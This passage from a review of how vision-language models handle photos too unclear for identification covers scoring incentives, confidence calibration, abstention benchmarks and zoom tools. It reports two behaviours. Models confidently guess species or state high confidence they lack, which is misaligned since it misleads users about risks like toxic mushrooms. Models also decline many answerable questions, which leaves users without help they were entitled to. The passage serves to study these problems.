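which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The guess at 55% would then lose 0.8 points on average, and "I don't know" would be the better reply. A target of 90% raises the penalty to nine points. Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty might reflect the harm a mistake would do, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the situation.

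Tests of photo identification can create the same incentive. WorldVQA gives no credit for an answer that is too broad, so a model that is unsure which kind of flower a photo shows will score better on average by naming its best guess than by answering "flower".

The proof shows which answer earns the most points, but it doesn't measure how much such tests have influenced today's chatbots. Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong at that stage. This result applies to facts that follow no pattern. Mushroom names fit that description only partly, because their wording seldom follows from the mushroom's appearance, but photos of a species share features that a model can learn.

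Later training can also make confidence less accurate. One example is reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a high reward. GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before this training and less so afterwards.

How often models guess varies widely. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures it with *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one when the test came out. The benchmark's score takes away a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a refusal, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%.

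*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' revised test of October 2026, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Artificial Analysis' October announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Its November announcement, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, lists 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

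These rates measure wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, rather than of all questions. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest has a rate of 50% but gives only 10 wrong answers. A model that answers 40 correctly and has a rate of 11% gives about 7 wrong answers and leaves 53 questions without a full answer. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

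Developers evidently have some control over guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the test's pre-revision version, the rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. But the test covers factual knowledge, not photos, so a model that declines to answer a legal question may still name a mushroom from a picture that doesn't show enough to identify it.

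### Confidence in thickening fog

Fauzan and Surya (2026) tested whether confidence falls when the visual evidence disappears, in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* They added artificial fog to 1,000 everyday photos, most of them outdoor scenes, and drew a red box around one object in each. Five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters chose the object's name from four options. One model was tested on only 600 of the photos and another on only 400.

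The fog follows a physical formula in which the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is e^(−3.912z/V), where z is the object's distance and V is the visibility. At 13.8 metres, a typical distance in these photos, an object keeps about 42% of its contrast when visibility is 62.5 metres, 3% when it is 15.6 metres and 0.1% when it is 7.8 metres. Fauzan and Surya reduced the visibility in eight steps, from 250 metres to just under 2.

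Accuracy hardly changed until visibility fell below about 60 metres. It then dropped quickly, and at about 4 metres the models scored roughly the same as on a plain grey image. The table gives the results for the thickest fog, where guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy, clear photo | Accuracy, thickest fog | Token probability, thickest fog | Stated confidence, thickest fog |
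|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99% | 25% | 81% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 98% | 24% | 68% | 93% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96% | 29% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99% | 31% | 84% | 61% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 85% | 25% | 38% | no usable number |

The first three models stated about the same confidence in the thickest fog as on clear photos. Given the plain grey image, Qwen3-VL-2B still stated 90% on average. Qwen3-VL-4B lowered its stated confidence from 95% to 61%, which was about 30 points too high. SmolVLM2's token probability fell with its accuracy, but it started too low, at 70% on clear photos where the model was right 85% of the time, and ended somewhat too high.

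In poor visibility, answers with a token probability above 90% were often wrong. When Fauzan and Surya combined the murkier fog levels with a similar set of simulated underwater photos, these answers were right only 45% of the time for Qwen3-VL-2B, 50% for InternVL3.5-2B and 46% for Gemma-4-E2B.

In lighter fog, token probability was a good guide to which answers were wrong. Qwen3-VL-2B's AUROC was 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 metres and 0.89 at 15.6 metres, where the model already got a quarter of the objects wrong. The AUROC fell to 0.53 only in the thickest fog. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a similar contrast in two small models shown degraded photos, where stated confidence stayed nearly constant while token probability still helped to detect errors. Chatbot users normally don't see token probabilities, the better of the two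 signals.

Asking for caution didn't help much. Fauzan and Surya told two of the models to give a low number if the image was too unclear to be sure. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence rose from 90% to 96%, and InternVL3.5-2B's fell only from 94% to 90%. (Most of the models did recognise the problem when the question offered "I cannot tell" as an option, which the next section covers.)

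Standard tests can miss this failure. The five severity levels of fog in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of artificial image defects, correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. At these levels, the models' accuracy stayed within five points of their accuracy on clear photos, so a developer using only that test would conclude fog was not a problem.

The experiment covers small models, artificial fog and everyday categories that don't resemble each other closely. But in a mushroom photo, the mushroom is usually plainly visible and only the ring or the cup is missing. That should, if anything, make overconfidence more likely, because a model whose confidence barely falls when the whole object disappears is unlikely to become less confident when a small part of it does. Larger chatbots may react differently, as the drop in Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence suggests.

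### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

One number can't show whether the model is unsure of what is in the photo or of what follows from it. A chatbot may be certain that a ring rules out most termite mushrooms but unable to tell whether this mushroom has one. In April 2026 Xiao and colleagues published a training method that separates the two. The model first describes the image and rates its visual confidence, then reasons towards an answer and rates its confidence in the reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, v and r:

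2vr / (v + r).

With a visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9, this gives 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6. The lower rating therefore counts for more.

The method builds on RLCR, an earlier method that rewards a model for being right and subtracts the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%, so the reward favours low confidence when an answer is likely to be wrong. Visual confidence can't be scored this way because nobody has marked each image description as right or wrong, so Xiao and colleagues estimate it. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the probabilities of the words in the description change, an idea similar to the one behind the Visual Sensitivity Index. They also check how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible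 words. A description counts as reliable if it depends strongly on the image and the model concentrated its probability on a few words.

This estimate is useful but imperfect. Xiao and colleagues tested it on 1,500 descriptions labelled correct or incorrect by Gemini 3 Pro, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.746.

They trained the models on 12,000 questions and tested them on 13 benchmarks. The table shows average results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

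| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| RLCR, one confidence score | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| RLCR with two scores | 70.1% | 0.164 | 0.682 |
| Full VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model also came from RLCR. The rest came from estimating visual certainty and penalising wrong answers more heavily when their descriptions had little support in the image. Asking for two ratings made almost no difference by itself. For the 8-billion-parameter version, ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071.

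Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from a set of mathematical questions. Without them, average confidence was 69.8% for the untrained model, 53.2% for RLCR and 21.8% for VL-Calibration. With the images, VL-Calibration's confidence was 83.4%, so it hadn't just become less confident about everything.

The tests cover models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and consist mostly of mathematics, geometry and other reasoning tasks. On A-OKVQA, which uses everyday photos, the 4-billion-parameter model's ECE was already low and barely changed with training, from 0.022 to 0.017. Its AUROC rose from 0.584 to 0.695, so its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better after training. None of the 13 benchmarks tests whether a model can name look-alike species or products.

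### Whether the confidence depends on the description

If visual confidence works as intended, it should change when the description of the image changes. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They replaced only the description, keeping the image, question, reasoning and answer the same, and compared the probabilities the model gave to each confidence rating before and after. They measured the change on a scale from 0 to 1 and treated anything up to 0.1 as practically no change.

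In the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, about 40% of the replacements had practically no effect on its stated confidence. After VL-Calibration training, 82–90% had practically none. The increase was smaller in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 64–73% to 70–79%. The training improved the match between confidence and accuracy, but it also made confidence depend less on what the model wrote about the image.

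Yang and colleagues then prevented the models from using any of their written reasoning, including the description, when they stated their confidence. Averaged over ten benchmarks, this lowered the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's confidence by 4.3 points and raised the VL-Calibration version's by 1.2 points.

Next, the researchers planted single errors, such as a wrong colour or count in the description, a false step in the reasoning or a wrong final answer. An error lowered confidence by an average of 5.9 points before VL-Calibration and only 5.3 points after it. Errors in the description had the least effect.

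More than half of the VL-Calibration model's replies contained phrases expressing doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", but its confidence did not systematically drop after them.

The image stayed available in all of these tests, so a model could have judged its answer from the picture and ignored the description. That would fit the large drop in VL-Calibration's confidence when Xiao and colleagues removed the image. It fits the planted errors less well, because a model that rechecked the picture should often have detected that the description contradicted it and become less confident.

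Yang and colleagues offer another explanation for the good ECE. A model can learn roughly how often it is right on each kind of question and state that figure, without checking whether it has seen the particular image correctly. A model that had learned it was right about 60% of the time on white mushrooms could state 60% for every one of them. Its confidence would be calibrated on such photos, but it would be the same whether the mushroom's ring was visible or its stalk was hidden in the grass.

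The evidence comes mainly from mathematical questions and from the Qwen3-VL family. A check on InternVL3.5-8B gave similar results, but its language model also comes from Qwen, so it isn't an independent case. The method would suit look-alikes well. An experimenter could take a photo of an Amanita with a clear ring, change "a ring around the stalk" to "a bare stalk" in the model's description, and ask for its confidence in "Amanita" again. If the model still answers 90%, the experimenter can't rely on that figure as a sign that it took the ring into account.

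## When a photo cannot settle the answer and the model should decline

When a photo does not show enough to identify an object, the model should decline to name it or give only a broader name that the photo supports. Multimodal models seldom do either unprompted, although many can tell that a photo is insufficient if they are asked directly.

### What a photo can leave out

The American crow and the fish crow look almost identical, and bird-watchers tell them apart mainly by their calls. Even a sharp, close photo isn't enough to identify either bird unless the location rules out the other. Many other species can be identified from a good photo, but the bird may be facing away or too distant, or a branch may hide its wing.

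*VB* (Tripathi, 2026), a test of whether models can tell what is visible in a photo, sorts such cases by cause because each calls for a different remedy. If something blocks the view, the photographer can move it or change position. If the feature is outside the frame, the camera has to point elsewhere, and if it is too dark or too far away, more light or a closer shot may help. Some features need magnification, and some aren't visual at all. The white mushroom from the first section, with its buried cup, has several of these problems.

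*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) examines why 926 questions about unedited photos were unanswerable. The relevant detail was too small or unclear in 52% of cases, hidden or not visible in 44%, and cut off by the edge of the frame in 11%, with some questions having more than one cause. Only 2% needed information from outside the picture. But a language model wrote these questions, mostly about counts, colours, positions and text. That last share is probably much larger for birds and mushrooms, where a call or a smell can identify the species.

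### How RealBirdID collected its photos

Lawrence and colleagues published RealBirdID, the bird test mentioned in the first section, in March 2026. They started with 1.4 million bird observations on iNaturalist and took the first photo from each. They used software to discard photos with no detectable bird or poor image quality, which left 410,000. They then kept observations with at least two contributors and one identification at genus level, and removed photos of dead birds, eggs and feathers.

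Next, a program searched the comments for explanations of why nobody could name the species. It kept birds that the community had identified only to a genus or broader group, which produced 5,300 candidates. An expert checked some of them with a professional field guide, discarded doubtful cases and used the mistakes to improve the search. About 3,400 photos remained, and the final benchmark has 3,253.

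For every unanswerable photo, the team collected photos of all the species the bird could have been, usually every species in its genus. These 31,885 answerable photos cover 3,442 species and come from observations where at least two-thirds of the identifiers agreed on the species. Both sets use the same question, "What is the species of this bird?", so a model can't detect an unanswerable case from the wording.

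The labels have some weaknesses. People on iNaturalist can see where and when someone observed a bird, and often several photos of it, so a photo labelled answerable may not settle the species by itself. Some observations labelled unanswerable include a clearer photo later in the series. The set is also uneven, with crows and ravens, large gulls and kingbirds making up about 29% of the unanswerable photos.

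### Species, genus and the photos in between

The table shows how often models named the right species and genus. BioCLIP is a contrastive encoder trained on pictures of living things. It chose from a list of all the species, while the multimodal models answered freely.

| Model | Species, answerable photos | Genus, answerable photos | Genus, unanswerable photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 17.0% | 57.0% | 57.6% |
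| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 52.8% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 45.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.7% | 40.6% | 52.6% |
| InternVL3 | 1.5% | 16.7% | 34.7% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran without tools and with the least reasoning their settings allowed, so these scores probably understate what a chatbot can do today. A newer encoder, BioCLIP-2, reached 41% for species and 76% for genus, but its training data included more than half of the answerable photos. Naming species is still hard for recent models. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a test from November covering many kinds of organism, reports 26.9% for the best of 18 models.

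To test whether confidence could separate the two sets of photos, Lawrence and colleagues made each model decline whenever the probability of its top species fell below a threshold. They varied the threshold and compared the share of unanswerable photos declined with the share of answerable photos declined. The resulting score is the AUROC from the previous section on a scale of 0 to 100, where 50 is chance. The multimodal models scored between 39 and 46, and BioCLIP scored 49.6. The encoder SigLIP scored highest, at 53.2. Other measures of confidence gave similar results.

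A score below 50 means the models tended to be more confident about the unanswerable photos. This may be because many of those photos show birds from well-known groups such as crows and gulls, while the answerable ones include thousands of less familiar species. Every model in the table also named the genus correctly more often on the unanswerable photos. The models' probabilities may mostly reflect how familiar a bird looks, which has little to do with whether the photo shows enough to identify the species. Comparing photos within a single genus would remove some of this effect and might bring the scores closer to 50, but there is no sign that it would make them good.

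### Wording, and reasons that don't fit

In another experiment, Lawrence and colleagues counted a model as declining only if its written reply indicated that it couldn't name the species. They used three instructions that encouraged declining to different degrees, and worded each in 15 ways. With the plain question, four open models usually named a species even though every photo was unanswerable.

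Small changes in the wording of the instruction had large effects on some models. InternVL3's rate of declining typically ranged from about 3% to 23% between versions of the same instruction. Qwen2.5-VL declined 15% of the photos on average by default and 67% when told to refuse if unsure, but telling it that the photo might be unanswerable had no such effect. Gemma 3 stayed at 1% to 2% whatever the instruction. These rates cover only unanswerable photos, so they don't show how many answerable ones Qwen2.5-VL would also have declined when told to refuse if unsure.

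The models' reasons for declining were often wrong. Qwen2.5-VL cited poor image quality in every case where that was the problem, but also in 42% of the cases where the problem was the angle or something blocking the view. When only the bird's call could have identified the species, hardly any model mentioned sound. How often the models declined didn't depend much on the problem. The model that declined most often did so for 28% of the poor-quality photos, 29% of those with a bad angle and 28% of those where the call was needed.

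A model that gives the wrong reason for declining can waste the user's effort. If it says a photo of a crow is too blurry, the user will go back for a sharper one, which won't help. A recording of the call might have identified the bird.

### What a range map adds

Bird-watchers use location to shorten the list of possible species. Lawrence and colleagues did the same with SINR, a model that estimates which species live at given coordinates. For photos with a known location, they removed the unlikely species from each photo's list and repeated the tests.

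A combined measure of how accurate and specific the names were rose from an average of 57.2 to 88.1 out of 100, and the differences between models almost disappeared. Users may see a smaller improvement, though, because the shortened lists probably drew on the known genus as well as a map. The lists almost always contained only species from the correct genus, and a map alone couldn't narrow them that far, since birds of many genera share any patch of woodland.

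The maps did little to separate answerable from unanswerable photos. The average score rose from 45.8 to 47.7, still below chance. Encoders improved, but multimodal models got worse.

One possible reason is that removing species raises the probability of those that remain. Suppose a model gives the American crow 30%, the fish crow 30% and crows from other continents 40%. A map of the eastern United States rules out the last group and raises the other two to 50% each. The model is now more confident in both names but has no new evidence for choosing between them. The people on iNaturalist had usually seen the location too, and they still couldn't settle the species.

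### Newer models and the direct question

He and Chen's September 2026 benchmark, VAD-R, includes more recent models. Its questions cover counts, positions, text and attributes such as colour in ordinary photos. The team removed questions whose wording gave away whether they were answerable. The test set has 300 questions, half of them unanswerable. In a manual check of 100 test examples, 93% of the labels were correct.

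Each model first received only the photo and the question. In a separate run, it had to indicate whether the photo contained enough information to answer.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined without a prompt | Unanswerable questions detected when asked | Answerable questions accepted when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
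| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

Attribute questions are the closest to checking a diagnostic feature, such as wing colour. Without a prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini declined 2.4% of the unanswerable attribute questions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 26.2%.

In Qwen2.5-VL, the internal activity just before an ordinary answer already separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 when He and Chen asked directly whether a question was answerable. The gap between the first two columns therefore isn't just a result of the direct question suggesting that an answer might be impossible. Their explanation is that training mostly rewards models for producing an answer. The result also helps explain the fog experiment in the previous section, where most of the small models reported that they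 couldn't see the object once "I cannot tell" was among the options. A test that offers this option measures whether a model can detect the problem, which is a poor guide to whether it will mention the problem unprompted.

These are mostly the smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' models. But *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) reported similar behaviour in an earlier test of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test used exam questions that included pictures and had been changed so that nobody could answer them. By default, GPT-5 declined 4.9% of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2%. When the instructions warned of consequences for wrong answers, the rates rose to 37.2% and 41.7%. With the warning, accuracy on the answerable questions fell by 6.5 points for GPT-5 and one point for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

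How often the model declined depended on the kind of evidence that was missing. With a warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5% of the questions that asked for something impossible, such as a detail of an object that didn't exist. It declined only 26.2% when the question made sense but the important part of the picture was masked or cropped. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models try to recover an answer when some of the evidence remains. A photo of a mushroom with its base in the soil is a case of this kind, because the picture looks complete.

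### When an answer is worth the risk

Whether a model should name a species depends on how likely the name is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do. The scoring rule in the previous section derived the penalty for a wrong answer from a confidence target. The calculation also works the other way round, from the penalty to the target. If a right name earns one point and a wrong one costs k, a name that has a probability p of being right earns

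p − k(1 − p)

on average. This is above zero only if p(1 + k) > k, or

p > k/(1 + k).

With k = 1, a wrong name loses as many points as a right one gains, so the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. With k = 9, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If the probability of "termite mushroom" is 55%, giving that name gains an average of 0.10 points with k = 1 (0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10) and loses an average of 3.5 points with k = 9 (0.55 − 9 × 0.45 = −3.5).

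The penalty can also depend on which name the model gives. If it calls a termite mushroom an Amanita, the picker misses a meal, so k = 1 may be reasonable for that mistake. But someone could die from eating an Amanita that the model called a termite mushroom. If that mistake is 999 times as bad as a right answer is good, the model would have to be more than 99.9% sure before it answered "termite mushroom", and a photo of a mushroom still in the ground is unlikely to justify that confidence.

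The rule works only if p is close to the true probability. A chatbot that is 95% confident but right 60% of the time would pass the 90% threshold and lose an average of three points per answer.

### Coverage and error rate

A stricter threshold produces fewer wrong names but also fewer names overall. Coverage is the share of photos for which the model gives a name, and the error rate is the share of those names that are wrong. For example, a well-calibrated model given 100 photos might be 95% sure of 40 and get 38 right, 80% sure of 30 and get 24 right, and 40% sure of the last 30 and get 12 right.

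| The model answers if it is at least | Coverage | Error rate | Points, k = 1 | Points, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% sure | 100% | 26% | 48 | −160 |
| 80% sure | 70% | 11% | 54 | −10 |
| 95% sure | 40% | 5% | 36 | 20 |

The best threshold is the middle one for k = 1 and the strictest one for k = 9, as the rule predicts. A coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage for every possible threshold. The more steeply the error rate falls as coverage shrinks, the more useful the model's confidence is.

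On RealBirdID's answerable photos, dropping the models' least certain answers removed many errors about difficult species. GPT-5's accuracy at naming species was 10.4% when it had to answer every time and 21.5% when averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of photos answered). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 12.7% and 21.4%. But dropping uncertain answers didn't pick out the unanswerable photos.

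Tripathi's benchmark has 300 yes-or-no questions, each with a clear answer, about what is visible in a photo, and the instructions allowed models to abstain. GPT-5 abstained on 78 questions and was right on 85.1% of the rest. The older GPT-4o abstained on only 16 and was right on 83.1% of the rest. GPT-5 therefore gave about 189 right answers and 33 wrong ones, while GPT-4o gave about 236 right and 48 wrong.

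GPT-5 avoided 15 errors but gave up 47 right answers. Under the scoring rule, this raises the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 47/15, or about 3.1 points. With k = 9, both models would score far below zero, and a model that declined every question would score higher than either.

Declining low-confidence answers doesn't help if the model's confidence is misleading. In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's less confident answers tended to be right more often than its more confident ones, so a higher confidence threshold would have removed the answers more likely to be right. Among the nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its incorrect ones.

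### Stopping at the genus

A model that can't choose between two crows can still call the bird a crow. Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), worked out how a classifier should choose between a narrow name and a broader one. A name counts as correct if it is the object's category or any broader category that contains it. Since "thing" would then always be correct, they also reward each correct name for the information it provides:

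r = log₂ N − log₂ n,

where N is the number of narrow categories in total and n is the number that the name covers.

In a list of 16 bird species, four of which are crows, naming the right species gives 4 bits of information, because log₂ 16 = 4. "Crow" gives 2 bits and "bird" gives none. The probability of a broader name is the sum of the probabilities of the species it covers. If the probability is 50% for the American crow, 40% for the fish crow and 5% for the other two crows together, it is 95% for "crow".

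The classifier picks the name with the highest value of (r + λ) × p, where λ controls how much being right counts compared with being specific. With λ = 0, "American crow" scores 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and "crow" scores 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, so the classifier names the species. With λ = 1, the scores are 2.5 and 2.85, so it answers "crow". Deng and colleagues search for the smallest λ that reaches a required accuracy, such as 90%.

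On a set of photos in 1,000 categories, an ordinary classifier gave the right narrow name 41.5% of the time. A new classifier that could also use broader names was then required to be 90% accurate. It gave a narrow name for 28% of the photos and a broader but still informative one for 55%. For the other 17% it said only "entity", which is the same as declining. It could also give a correct broad name to objects from categories it had never learned. That would be useful for rare species missing from its training, which a model limited to the species names it has learned would always get wrong.

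The approach needs trustworthy probabilities for the broader names, but current models often get those names wrong too. On RealBirdID's unanswerable photos, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got the genus wrong about 40% of the time. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, the 18 models averaged 12.3% for species, 24.7% for genus and 38.2% for family. They averaged 72.5% for phylum, the broadest level, but half of the photos showed chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so answering "chordate" every time would score 50%.

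*Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision–Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures that give partial credit to broad answers, which WorldVQA counts as wrong. Both compare the path from the top of the classification down to the model's answer with the path down to the true label. Hierarchical precision is the share of the answer's path that is correct, and hierarchical recall is the share of the true path that the answer covers. Calling a train "a mode of transport" gets a precision of 1.00, because nothing in the answer is wrong, and a recall of 0.75, because it leaves out detail.

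By these measures, GPT-4 gave the most specific answers of eight models on iNaturalist photos, but it did not have the highest precision because it often named a wrong species where other models gave more general answers. Asking for a specific answer raised recall and lowered precision in most of the models that responded to the instruction, but it raised both in GPT-4.

Partial credit based on family trees can be misleading when mistakes are dangerous. Suppose the path to the deadly *Amanita exitialis* has five steps: fungi, Agaricales, its family, *Amanita* and the species. A model that answers with the edible Caesar's mushroom, another *Amanita*, gets four of the five steps right and scores 0.8 on both precision and recall, yet someone who trusted that answer could die. The answer "*Amanita*" has the same recall but a precision of 1.0, and it should deter people from eating the mushroom.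 For mushrooms, the score would need to include the penalty for each kind of mistake.

### The cost of declining too often

Declining has a cost as well, which the scoring rule has so far set to zero. If it costs d points, for instance because the user gives up or turns to a less careful tool, a model should answer when

p > (k − d)/(1 + k).

With k = 9 and d = 1, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%.

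He and Chen found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether a question was answerable, detected nearly all the unanswerable ones but rejected 61.6% of the answerable ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 photos are unanswerable and a chatbot declines at the same rates. It would decline about 20 unanswerable photos and 49 answerable ones, so 71% of its refusals would be unnecessary. At GPT-5.4-mini's rates, it would decline 18 unanswerable photos and 8 answerable ones, so 31% would be unnecessary.

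Adding a second model to check the first can have the same effect. Madhusudhan and colleagues used a verifier that could approve an answer or replace it with "I don't know". With the verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 82.9% of the unanswerable exam questions, up from 1.2%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. GPT-5 lost less accuracy, falling from 68.3% to 53.6%, and declined 61.7% of the unanswerable questions. Letting the two models discuss the answer for up to three rounds did not consistently improve the results.

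Training can achieve a better balance between declining and answering. He and Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to decide first whether a question is answerable, then to give an explanation and answer consistent with that decision. The three-billion-parameter version had declined 13.3% of the unanswerable questions in VAD-R. After training it declined 86.0% and still answered 86.7% of the answerable ones. The same model declined only 28% of the unanswerable questions when it was fine-tuned on short answers and refusals without the separate decision. The training questions came from the same benchmark as the test, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. On a different benchmark, with code, geometry, tables and photos, the trained model did about as well as GPT-4o at detecting unanswerable questions.

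A model can also give a useful reply without identifying the species. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) describes a user who wanted to cook some "delicious mushrooms" and sent a photo that didn't show which species they were. Several versions of a model replied that the mushrooms appeared to be death caps, and one added cooking methods for shop-bought mushrooms. The warning was cautious, but the photo was no better evidence for death caps than for edible mushrooms. The paper recommends conditional help, in which the model doesn't name the species and offers cooking advice only for mushrooms the user already knows are edible.

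## How zooming, feature checks and outside references can reduce errors

A chatbot that declines to name a look-alike avoids an error but leaves the user without an identification. To identify more objects correctly, the model can zoom in, check features one at a time, compare the photo with references or consult a specialised classifier. Developers can also train it to do these things better. Several of these methods raise accuracy considerably in tests, but often on tasks other than telling look-alikes apart.

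### Zooming in on part of a photo

To zoom, a model needs the original photo and a tool that can crop it. The model chooses a rectangle, the software cuts it out and enlarges it, and the model receives the crop as an extra image before answering. Google introduced a version of this for Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) explains that the model writes short programs to crop, rotate or mark up an image, then inspects the result and can repeat the process. It reports a gain of 5% to 10% on most vision benchmarks but no test on species.

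The gain can be much larger when the evidence is tiny. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions about crowded scenes such as shop shelves, maps and street views. For 99% of the questions, the part of the picture with the answer covers no more than 1% of its area.

| Model | Correct without cropping | Correct with cropping | Crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 56.0% | 3.7 |
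| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 13.1% | 36.8% | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 31.2% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3% | 11.4% | 1.6 |

Three people scored 63% by majority vote. GPT-5.4 cropped three times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro but gained less than half as much, so cropping more often doesn't necessarily produce better crops.

A model that crops also writes more text before it answers, and that alone could help. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues replaced every crop with a black image of the same size and changed nothing else. They found that success depended on what the real crops showed.

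The contribution of cropping is harder to measure in models trained to zoom. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on text reasoning alone, without crops, produced strong gains. It also cites *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) as evidence that tool-use training can improve the model itself, apart from its use of the tool. Comparing a model before and after zoom training therefore overstates what the crops add.

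In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of a crop in more detail. They collected questions that three open models first got wrong but answered correctly after receiving a crop of the relevant area. They then tried weaker forms of help on the same questions, and repeated each one on a random area of the same size as a control.

In the hardest setting, the models' first view had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original image. Enlarging the relevant area of this view, without restoring any lost detail, corrected 47% to 73% of the failures, while enlarging a random area corrected 1% to 3%. In most of these cases, the evidence remained after the image was shrunk but took up too few visual tokens for the model to use it. The original pixels were needed to correct at most 23% to 50% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, and 12% to 23%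 when the first view had a quarter as many pixels as the original.

Ge and colleagues found that enlarging objects made them easier to recognise, up to 6 to 12 times their size in the first view, which is encouraging for small features. Cropping from the original photo can preserve more detail than enlarging a resized copy. If resizing has shrunk a mushroom's ring from 15 pixels wide to 8, enlarging it eightfold would make it 64 pixels wide with only 8 pixels' worth of detail, whereas a crop from the original would have 15.

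Zooming is less reliable when the model has to choose the area itself. In that experiment, the researchers supplied the correct area. When the models had to find it themselves in the smallest images, the boxes they drew covered the target for only 19% to 62% of the questions. Of the wrong answers that a correct crop had fixed, 33% to 78% stayed wrong with the models' own boxes, whatever form of help followed.

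A generous crop is safer than a tight one. Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, used grids of muffin and chihuahua pictures, where the relevant area is known exactly. Of the measures they compared, the share of that area inside the crop was most closely related to accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also reports good results from models whose crops were larger than necessary but contained all the evidence. A crop of the white mushroom should therefore include the whole stalk down to the soil, not just the place where a ring ought to be.

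All of this concerns finding and reading small things, and the one direct test on look-alike species found almost no benefit from an extra close-up. In *FieldGuideRAG*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL an extra crop of the body part that distinguishes a bird from similar species. The model named 52.2% of the birds correctly with this crop, 51.6% with a crop of a random body part and 51.9% with no extra crop. The photos had already been trimmed to the bird, which left less to gain, and a sharper view can't supply a name that the model never learned.

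### Checking features before naming

A feature check tries to put the steps of an identification key into the prompt:

1. List the candidates, without using a name that the user suggested.
2. State which features separate them.
3. Examine each feature and record it as present, absent or not visible.
4. Give a narrow name only if the visible features rule out the other candidates.

*Exploring MLLMs for ultra-fine-grained agricultural classification* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested parts of this procedure on soybean leaves. The models were given three reference photos of each of ten varieties and had to assign each leaf to one of them.

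| Prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the variety directly | 35.0% | 45.7% |
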